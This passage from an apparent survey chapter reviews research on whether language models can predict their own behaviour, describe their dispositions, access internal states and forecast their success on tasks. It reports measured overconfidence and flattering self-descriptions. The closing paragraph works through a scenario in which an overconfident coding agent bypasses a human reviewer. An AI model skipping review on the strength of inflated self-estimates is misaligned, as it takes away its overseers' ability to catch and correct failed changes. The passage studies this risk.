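Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so greater general ability cannot explain both results. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers. Without further training in self-prediction, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

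The advantage disappeared in harder cases. Models could not beat the simple guess when asked about long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether it would change an answer under pressure, but GPT-4o predicted this about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. Training models in self-prediction also did not clearly improve their coordination with copies of themselves, a task where an embedded agent's self-model would be especially useful.

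#### Two explanations of the advantage

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by silently computing the answer and then reading off the property. This would explain why such predictions fail for long outputs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could make predictions this way without monitoring its own reasoning.

Song and colleagues offer a different explanation in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. They compared models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. After allowing for similarity between models, they found that a model's judgements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted another model's.

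These objections matter for privileged access, but much less for the self-models in formal theories. Self-AIXI, for example, needs accurate probabilities for its own actions, however it gets them. One of Binder and colleagues' tests comes close to measuring such probabilities. Training reduced the average error in Llama's probabilities for features of its own answers from 23 points to 8.7. But these were single short answers, whereas the agent on the island had to predict a long series of later choices in a situation it had never experienced. The models' failures with long outputs suggest that this would be much harder.

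### Describing dispositions

A model may describe its tendencies correctly even if it cannot predict its particular answers. Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them, and the models could then describe it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) reports that a very small adjustment to a model's weights is enough to produce this effect, and that adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity reproduces it in full. The ability may therefore rest on a simple mechanism specific to one kind of behaviour rather than on a general capacity for self-observation.

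In a related experiment discussed in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected preferences. The models could report these preferences, which nobody could have guessed from common sense. But training might also have stored a fact about the preferences, which the models could then recall without observing how they make choices.

Ordinary self-descriptions are much less accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked them to predict the results. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but it was 0.28 when they were asked about "capable AI agents in general" rather than about themselves. The models seemed to be using a general theory of how AI systems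 behave, and asking about themselves mainly made the answers more flattering. The strongest models showed no detectable improvement in knowledge specific to themselves.

Training a model on its own record improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed the behaviour the model was predicting. Learning about itself also changes Self-AIXI's behaviour, because its self-model helps determine its actions. But Self-AIXI changes its behaviour by recalculating which action is best, while training can change a language model's behaviour for unrelated reasons.

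### Testing for privileged access

To test cleanly whether a model has privileged access to its own workings, researchers need to ask it about a fact that other models cannot infer from its output. One candidate is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song and colleagues had models write a sentence and judge whether their own temperature was high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence.

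*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) found that models had no advantage in judging themselves. A model that had followed an instruction to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high sampling temperature, whatever the real setting was. This shows that one kind of self-report relied on evidence that an outside observer could also see, but it leaves open whether models have access to other internal states.

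In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey tested this more directly by placing a concept in a model's internal activity and checking whether the model noticed. The models showed limited introspective awareness. Lindsey interprets the self-prediction results more cautiously. On this interpretation, a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models because it has the same learned concepts as the model it is predicting, and this does not require any awareness of its own processing.

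The agent in the five-and-ten problem has access to its own source code, which is the closest the formal theories come to privileged access. Noticing an inserted concept is a far weaker ability, so these experiments give little reason to expect a language model to face that agent's difficulties.

### Forecasting success

An agent that forecasts its own success has to combine knowledge of the task with knowledge of itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the ideal forecast after history h as

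P(the agent eventually succeeds | h)

If success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of 0 and there is no discounting, an agent's probability of success is the expected return of its own policy. This return accounts for the agent's later mistakes, unlike the value in the Bellman optimality equation, which assumes optimal actions. Forecasts of success therefore test whether an agent can estimate a quantity it needs for planning, although a wrong forecast does not show whether the agent has misjudged the task or itself.

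#### Forecasts before and during a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident on average, but most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and more capable Claude models did better on both measures, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend.

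Longer tasks give an agent a chance to learn from its progress. Barkan and colleagues asked models to forecast their chance of success again after every step of 499 software tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three later models on 100 harder software tasks. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated the first copy's chance of success from the record so far or from the finished code.

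| Model | Tasks solved | Forecast a quarter of the way through | Forecast three quarters through | Forecast from finished code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

The forecasts fell during the work, but by about as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on tasks it failed. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the chance that a solved task had a higher forecast than a failed one was only 53% at both points, close to the 50% expected by chance. A separate copy made the forecasts, so the experiment tests what a model can tell about an agent like itself, not whether the working agent had private information about its own progress.

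A designer can correct some of this overconfidence without improving the agent's self-knowledge. Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts from finished code, which reduced the forecasts' average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. The correction lowers forecasts that are too high overall, but it cannot identify which tasks the model will fail.

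#### Results from late 2026

More capable models can still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, with two small models on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

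The gap between predicted and actual success can be much larger on research problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) had a model choose 87 open conjectures in geometry and estimate its chance of resolving each. Its estimates implied about 54 successes, but it resolved 9. It would have scored better on accuracy by answering 50% every time. The estimates were still useful for deciding what to try first, because a randomly chosen conjecture that it resolved had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than a randomly chosen one that it did not.

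Comparing these figures across model generations is difficult because researchers give newer models harder tasks. A model that always forecast a 75% chance of success could look well calibrated on one set of tasks and very overconfident on a harder one. In tests by Suvarna and colleagues, all three models lowered their forecasts on a harder set, but their success rates fell by more.

#### From forecasts to decisions

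Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models' forecasts guide their choices. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models had an even chance of being able to complete each one. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Every model came close to maximising expected utility given the probabilities it stated, but those probabilities were too high.

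This result suggests that a language model can choose roughly as expected utility theory recommends even when it is wrong about its own abilities, at least in simple decisions with stated payoffs.

The same combination could make an agent bypass useful oversight. Suppose that, as in the off-switch game, a coding agent's change earns 10 if it works and −10 if it fails, and that a human reviewer makes the wrong decision on 30% of changes. An agent that gives its change a 73% chance of working thinks it is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer, so it goes ahead without review. If the true chance is 35%, the expected payoff is −3 for going ahead and 0.5 for waiting for the reviewer.
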